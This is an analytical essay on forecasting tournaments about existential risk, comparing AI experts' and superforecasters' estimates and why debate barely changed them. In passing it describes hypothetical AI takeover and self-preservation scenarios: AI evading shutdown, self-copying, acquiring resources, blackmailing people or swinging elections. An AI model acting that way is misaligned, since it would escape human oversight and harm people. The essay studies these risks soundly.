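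The research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, issued the call for applications, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The call asked for teams that could explain their forecasts well enough to change other people's views, ideally "in the right direction".

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes most of the process. Participants first answered alone. They then debated the questions online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate, after which everyone forecast individually again. In the last stage, participants read another team's conclusions and could revise their forecasts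 once more.

The organisers could not pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100. Even in 2100, humanity's survival would be only 1.03 times as likely under a forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction as under one of 3%. Tetlock and colleagues had already set out a plan for this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For questions with answers due by 2030, the organisers could reward accuracy. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. The institute also awarded prizes for good written explanations.

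### The final estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians for disasters caused by AI:

| AI-caused outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.34 | 35 | 3.56 |
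| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.97 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 | 1.84 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.30 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 37 | 3.61 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.09 |

The gap is larger in percentage points for later dates, but smaller on the other two measures. The AI experts saw a small danger even in the next eight years, while the superforecasters saw almost none.

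Under these definitions, an AI takeover that left billions of people alive would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. An expert who mainly feared a permanent loss of human control could therefore have given low estimates on both questions.

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in remote places, whereas an AI might have a reason to go after them. For biological risks, the superforecasters' medians add up to 1.8% for a catastrophe and 0.012% for extinction. These biological estimates come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing the questions could spread dangerous information.

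The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all dangers combined, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute found that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The two gaps are similar when measured as ratios. Experts put the risk of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, which is less than half a percentage point above the superforecasters' figure but 7.4 times as high. For AI, the experts' figure was 7.9 times as high.

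The superforecasters seem to have doubted extinction from any cause more than the experts did, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI. The institute also found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which supports this reading. Some of the disagreement about AI is probably about how hard it is to wipe out humanity by any means.

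The teams argued a good deal about this point in their written explanations, which Hadshar quotes at length. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to peoples who avoid all contact with the wider world, so an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Another team described how people might die without being hunted, for example if an AI reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

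Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The gap grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, but in log-odds it shrank by about a sixth, from 2.20 to 1.84. Only 21 to 23 experts answered, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that agreeing on timing would not have ended the disagreement.

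The groups were closer on what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. This is consistent with a low estimate of the risk, since someone who puts it at 0.38% can still think too few people are working on it.

### How little the debate changed

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, and the institute reports that this was true even of the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

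The few changes of view may have come early. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the first round of debate was probably moderately productive, but recalled that further discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks. If other teams were like his, experts and forecasters learned more from their own group than from the other, which they met only later. But the first round doesn't seem to have produced much of the drift to extremes that Sunstein described in like-minded groups, since so few people changed their views.

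The tournament had no comparison group, which would matter more if the groups had converged. Still, discussion could have pushed some estimates down while news about AI pushed them up.

Karger and colleagues find the result puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully sifting the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

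Both findings can also be explained without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100, however carefully they reasoned. Worried people may overestimate how worried others are because they spend their time with worried colleagues. Bias among the worried alone also cannot explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either.

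### Predicting other people's predictions

The organisers used reciprocal scoring to measure what they called intersubjective accuracy, or how well someone predicts other people's forecasts. They hoped it might be an early sign of who would turn out to be right about the distant future. Superforecasters scored better than experts. Within each group, too, people with higher scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

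Hadshar compares the best-scoring fifth of each group with everyone else. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had medians of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. The top fifth of AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts as a whole. On these figures, the best-scoring experts were closer to the typical superforecaster than to the typical expert, but there were only five of them.

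The scores measure knowledge of other participants, which people can have without knowing much about AI, so they don't show that the people who understood the debate best were right to worry less about AI. Suppose everyone assumes that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% will then predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, and someone at 10% will be far off, though neither has tried to work out what others think. If most superforecasters had been at 10%, the same assumption would have given the more worried person the better score.

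The scores are some evidence that familiarity mattered. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which gave them an advantage unrelated to judging risk.

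Hadshar points to some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over 80 years. The result is therefore a modest reason to give the lower estimates more weight. It would be a stronger reason if the tournament's more accurate short-range forecasters had also tended to give lower estimates of risk, but the institute later checked and found no such link.

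### Whether the tournament was a fair test

Several participants blamed the lack of persuasion on the tournament's conditions. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, participants had been working on the tournament for months and the organisers no longer required them to post. Another had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited over a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. They knew most of their roughly dozen teammates only by anonymous usernames. A third doubted that written comments posted hours or days apart could ever replace a conversation.

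The dropout rate was also high, at 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts. Yet the final median for catastrophe by 2100 includes forecasts from 30 of the 32 AI experts. Unless AI experts dropped out far less often than the other experts, some of those forecasts must have come from people who left early, some perhaps before they had debated with any superforecasters. Their estimates could not have moved in response to discussion they missed. This weakens the tournament as evidence that experts resist persuasion, although the institute's finding about the most active participants partly answers the objection.

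McCluskey complained that the debate was spread over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to cover more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

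McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. The full report says the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, along with graduate students and think-tank staff. It doesn't say how many were in each group, so such researchers may have been rare, or McCluskey's team may have lacked them by chance. Superforecasters have some reason to be unpersuaded by warnings about AI from people who have never built such systems.

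The experts probably weren't typical of their professions either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. An invitation to spend months debating existential risks presumably appealed most to experts who already took them seriously. If so, the tournament exaggerates the gap between superforecasters and the average AI researcher, but it still compares superforecasters with the kind of expert they most disagree with.

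The Forecasting Research Institute later tested some of these objections. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them discuss only that subject, which addresses the complaint about scattered attention. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants might have changed their minds soon afterwards. The institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, and most kept their estimates.

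The institute tested the effect of wording only on the public. When it asked for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the wording would matter less to experts, who mostly had settled views, and to superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a far smaller effect could still explain much of an eightfold gap between the two groups if it influenced one more than the other. The tournament was also short of machine-learning specialists, and only a new one with more of them could show whether they would have persuaded anyone.

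### Scoring the first forecasts in 2025

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups did. (The institute counts 172 questions, presumably because it counts each date separately.) Three of the questions asked how well AI systems would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

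| Result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Alone, each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent. Language models improved much faster than almost anyone expected, which could explain all four results, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one.

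Green technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both fields, but this proved right only for AI. That makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight, since they may have shared a common enthusiasm among experts for their own subject and been lucky that theirs advanced quickly.

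The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the educated public did far worse. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas.

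The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the years to 2025 well were about as worried about 2100 as people who had forecast them badly. Neither the skeptics nor the worried experts can therefore dismiss the other group as poor forecasters.

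The superforecasters have reason to expect faster progress in AI than they did in 2022, but this need not bring them close to the experts on the risk of extinction. In the survey after the tournament, they put that risk at only 1% by 2100 even assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. This was half of what the experts in that survey gave without that assumption. The experts have some reason to trust their sense of the pace of AI, but none of the 38 questions tested whether a highly capable AI would turn on people or whether people could stop it.

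The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of when AGI arrives, because they gave it nine times the probability, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AGI will kill anyone.

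## The 2023 project that paired worried experts with skeptics

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results thought the participants hadn't argued enough to change each other's minds. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also discussing a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project, in which 22 people discussed only AI risk. By the end, the median worried expert had lowered their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic had raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.12%.

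### How the project worked

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on how to test their dispute and must state each other's views fairly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute ran it. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

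Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable only if it kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had taken part in the tournament, put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Many of the skeptics still considered themselves worried about AI, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

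Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls, so each of the 22 participants spent only about three hours in them. Even with a few unmoderated calls, participants must have spent most of their time reading, writing and forecasting.

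The institute paid participants by the hour and asked for three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Part of the difference came from the skeptics' extra preparation. They read essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and other material that its staff recommended. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA. The concerned side's arguments therefore received more time than the skeptics' did.

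### Who changed their estimates and why

The gap between the medians shrank on all three measures, but by very different amounts.

| | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.81 |
| End | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| Change in the gap | | | −20% | −33% | −8% |

Almost all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group, but in log-odds the skeptics' tiny move accounts for about two fifths of it. The averages are less encouraging, because the skeptics' average moved away from the concerned group's, falling from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's average fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, and the log-odds gap between the two averages shrank by less than 2%.

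Every skeptic gave a lower risk estimate than every member of the concerned group, both at the start and at the end. The highest estimate among the skeptics fell from 3% to 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group fell from 4% to 2.4%.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians had started to discuss regulation. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made a slowdown in AI research seem more achievable. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three changes account for about three quarters of the fall in the group's average.

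The person who moved from 21% to 18% said the change came from thinking harder about regulation. The project may have encouraged that thinking, so the effects of news and deliberation can't be fully separated even here. Of the remaining three, one gave no reason, and another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The last had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. This is the clearest case in the concerned group of someone changing their estimate because of a fact relevant to the argument.

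Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, while another's rose only because they had corrected a typing error. If the worried side's arguments had been persuading the skeptics, more of them would probably have raised their estimates.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four possible explanations for the disagreement. One, suggested by Alexander, is that people hadn't engaged with the other side enough to understand it. To test this, the organisers asked participants at the end to name the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for it.

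The skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard. They gave little weight to theories without real examples. They also saw too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm people, expected humans to solve the control problem, and thought 2100 was too soon for AI to become that dangerous. The concerned participants reproduced most of this well, but their summary had no separate entry for the doubts about timing or about what AI systems would want. One person mentioned that an AI might see no point in killing everybody.

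These omissions could be accidental, since each person named only three arguments. They are still notable because Rosenberg and colleagues conclude elsewhere that timing and the goals of AI systems account for much of the disagreement.

The concerned group argued that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to make it safe and that competition would tempt companies to be careless. They also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same things to achieve them, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The skeptics' summary included all of this but left out the argument that survival would require many things to go right. It also put much more emphasis than the concerned group had on the case for caution about unlikely disasters.

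One concerned participant said in the survey that the best argument for the skeptics was that extinction requires several things to happen together, and that the best argument for the concerned was that survival does too. Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on which argument one starts from. If extinction requires five events in a row, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95^5, or about 77%, and the risk is 23%. None of these chances looks extreme, yet the results are close to the two groups' estimates.

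Rosenberg and colleagues call the survey moderate evidence that poor understanding does not explain the disagreement, which seems fair. The organisers judged for themselves how similar the summaries were and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, though some participants volunteered that their opponents had not. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. People can also learn to recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But Alexander's version of the objection, that the skeptics had never properly engaged with the arguments, is hard to maintain because they spent a median of 80 hours on them.

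### Why expectations for 2030 explain little

The groups might have disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years. In that case, their estimates should move closer if both assume the same event has happened. The organisers therefore asked both groups to estimate the risk assuming that some event, such as a particular advance in AI or a new law, had occurred by 2030.

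No single event would narrow the gap much. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer to one of the best questions would shrink it by about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The organisers didn't ask participants to imagine several events at once, so a combination of events might shrink it more.

Part of the reason is that consistent forecasters can't expect their estimates to rise on average, so a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, whatever the question. People may also imagine different versions of the same event. A worried person told that an AI has resisted being switched off might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless incident that technically fits the description.

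The results suggest that even if the two groups had agreed about any one of these events, they would still have disagreed about most of the risk. The results don't rule out that events over the next few years could bring the groups together, because participants were only guessing how they would react to them.

### What the groups expected over the next thousand years

The groups agreed that AI would become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said never. Some participants didn't think this displacement would necessarily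 be bad, so the dates aren't forecasts of a catastrophe.

The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Even very capable AI might leave a long tail of important tasks that need people, as happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical skills might lag behind its mental ones, and companies might run out of useful training data. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

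The concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development once it reached human level. They didn't think it would need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. They also expected AI to have much larger economic effects than the skeptics did. Their median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the skeptics, and every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's.

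The other large disagreement was about what goals an advanced AI would have. The skeptics accepted that its goals could be dangerous but saw no strong reason to expect this, given how many goals are possible. One put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some fellow skeptics would find that high. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes without trying to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned group replied that an AI might accept people's deaths in pursuit of some other goal, even if it did not aim to kill them.

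Their forecasts fit this account of the dispute. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. The skeptics were more worried than the concerned group that misuse would cause a large drop in human well-being, giving it a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%.

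At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

This near agreement comes from changing both the range of outcomes and the length of time. The figures below show the effect of each change. The first row uses the estimates from the end of the project.

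| AI-caused outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.34 |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 | 3.84 |
| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 | 1.88 |
| Any of the severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

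Measured in log-odds, most of the narrowing comes from including lesser harms, even before the period is extended. Measured in percentage points, including lesser harms widens the gap, and only the longer period brings the groups closer together. The skeptics therefore give low estimates of existential catastrophe both because they believe people would survive most disasters and because they expect the danger to come later.

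The timing still matters a great deal, because a government that accepted the skeptics' view would have generations to prepare, while one that accepted the concerned view might have two decades. The concerned group gave a median of 35% for the years before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the thousand years. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to more than the skeptics' total of 30% because medians needn't sum.) The groups also differed on the total, with at least three quarters of the concerned participants putting it above the skeptics' median.

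A forecast for the year 3000 deserves much less trust than one for 2030, and many participants on both sides stressed how uncertain they were. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less.

### Whether the dispute is about worldviews or values

The remaining explanation is that the groups differed in their general outlook on the world. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous first.

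This explanation is plausible but harder to test than the others. The evidence comes mainly from what participants wrote and from whose opinions they trusted. Each group said it would take more notice if people like its own members changed their minds. Outlooks are also hard to separate from long-term expectations, because someone who thinks the world changes slowly will naturally expect AI to take centuries to displace humans. The two explanations may describe the same disagreement at different levels.

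In Bayesian terms, the groups had different priors and gave the same arguments different likelihood ratios. That would explain why exchanging arguments did so little to narrow their disagreement, even if nobody was being stubborn. Some participants may also have been protecting their reputations or loyalties, and the project's results fit either explanation.

People with different worldviews don't necessarily have different values. One skeptic thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance, because both were far too high. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives broader evidence from public arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews often featuring AI researchers and executives. The researchers examined episodes from 2018 to March 2026, using language models to break each guest's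 argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The models then searched for the root disputes, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

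| Type of premise | Share of root disputes | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Disputes over definitions make up the rest. The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

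Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of what they said could miss a moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises, and these made up 42.5% of the value premises they found. The same method detected far more conflict over values in the debate about AI companions, where such conflict accounted for about a third of all disputes. That makes it less likely that the method just fails to detect conflicts over values.

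Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. The percentages also depend on how the models matched and sorted the disputes, which is harder than extracting an argument. In most pairs, the speakers had never answered each other, and guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts.

Like the 2023 project, the podcast study found that people mainly dispute what AI will do and how, not whether extinction would be bad. It can't test the claim about worldviews. If two guests disagree about how fast AI will improve because one distrusts long theoretical arguments, the method records a dispute over a forecast or a cause, not the distrust behind it. Koçak and colleagues deliberately make no claim about why speakers hold their premises.

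### How far the results reach

The 2023 project's most serious weakness as evidence about deliberation is that it had no comparison group. The concerned participants might have lowered their estimates just as much from reading the news. The tournament participants who gave new estimates in May 2023 offer a rough comparison for the skeptics, and most of them hadn't changed their estimates. There are no similar data on worried experts outside the project that spring, even though the concerned group's median changed the most.

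Regression to the mean is less of a problem than one might expect in a project that recruited extreme groups. The organisers chose the skeptics by their 2022 forecasts and the concerned participants mainly by recommendation. Anyone whose earlier answer was unusually extreme for them would probably have moved closer to their typical view before giving a first estimate in the new project.

With eleven people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest answer. One concerned participant moved from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than the participant had expected. If this person gave the median answer both times, the fall in the group's median was one person's reaction to events. The project is therefore good evidence that these 22 people didn't converge much, but poor evidence for the exact size of the change.

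The organisers also chose participants who were unlikely to be persuaded. The skeptics had kept their estimates low through four months of the tournament, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety. People with less settled views might have changed their estimates more. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, so the two groups mostly differed in expertise as well as opinion. The project therefore provides little evidence about how discussions between worried researchers and skeptics who build AI systems would turn out.

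Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants and the skeptics' reading material. This probably gave the skeptics able opponents, which makes their resistance more informative. If the arrangement had favoured the worried side, the skeptics would probably have become more worried, and they barely did. The bigger limitation is that the concerned group came largely from the effective altruism movement and its contacts. Worried experts from other backgrounds might have made different arguments, or found the skeptics' arguments more persuasive.

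Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group said the work had shown them when each side's theory held. Those scholars could usually run a study together and see the results. The participants in the 2023 project could agree on which results would matter, but they had to make their final estimates years before any of those results were available.

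## Which events each side said would change its estimate

Participants in the 2023 project considered events that could happen before 2030. The most informative one for the concerned group was well-known safety researchers becoming less worried, while for the skeptics it was superforecasters becoming more worried.

### How the participants found and tested cruxes

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, mostly in forum threads and video calls. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, 33 in all, and asked everyone to spend roughly ten minutes on each. They then chose four topics for longer forecasts of about an hour each: very fast economic growth, AI disasters of increasing size, American regulation, and AI systems that can copy themselves and avoid being switched off.

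For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers and each participant's overall estimate of the risk, the organisers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would put the risk at 28%. That possibility contributes 9.8 percentage points (35% of 28%) to her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that AI won't do this, so in that case her estimate would be 10.2/0.65, or 15.7%.

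This calculation also shows when answers contradict each other. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't consistently give a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 50%, because that possibility alone would make the risk 5%. The organisers asked people to correct such answers. They discarded 13 of 647 sets, either because the contradiction remained or because the answers implied that catastrophe would be impossible or certain without the event.

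### How much a person expects to learn

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a probability p, it is −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. VOI is a person's entropy now minus the entropy they expect to have after learning the answer. (Rosenberg and colleagues describe it as the expected improvement in a forecaster's score, which gives the same number.)

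With base-10 logarithms, Alice's figures are:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of this outcome | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | | 0.2173 |
| If the event happens | 28% | 35% | 0.2575 |
| If it doesn't | 15.7% | 65% | 0.1887 |

Her expected entropy afterwards is 35% of 0.2575 plus 65% of 0.1887, or 0.2128. The VOI is therefore 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of her current entropy, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum VOI. The concerned group's best real cruxes provide about the same share.

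A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to resolve. The entropy of that estimate is only 0.0034, about a seventieth of the entropy of a 25% estimate, and even the oracle's answer would almost certainly match what the skeptic already believed.

Suppose a skeptic gives the group's median answers about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. The skeptic sees a 1% chance that evaluators will find these abilities by 2030. The skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found them, and fall to 0.091% if they didn't. The VOI is about 0.00006, which is a small fraction of Alice's but about 2% of this skeptic's maximum. A low VOI can therefore come from someone who is willing to change their mind a great deal after an event they consider very unlikely.

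One skeptic saw roughly a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. During the project, they realised that expecting to become more worried meant their current forecast might be too low, and they raised it tenfold.

### The evidence each side was waiting for

The next table gives the median value of information (VOI) of several cruxes as a share of each person's maximum VOI. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

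| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
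| The median tournament superforecaster puts the risk of extinction by AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Different events would change each group's estimate. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median skeptic's. The median participant in each group gave such a solution a 5% chance. The skeptics gave more weight to lethal technology and to AI causing harm in practice, for example by swinging an election on its own initiative. This fits their view that killing everyone is hard and their distrust of long theoretical arguments.

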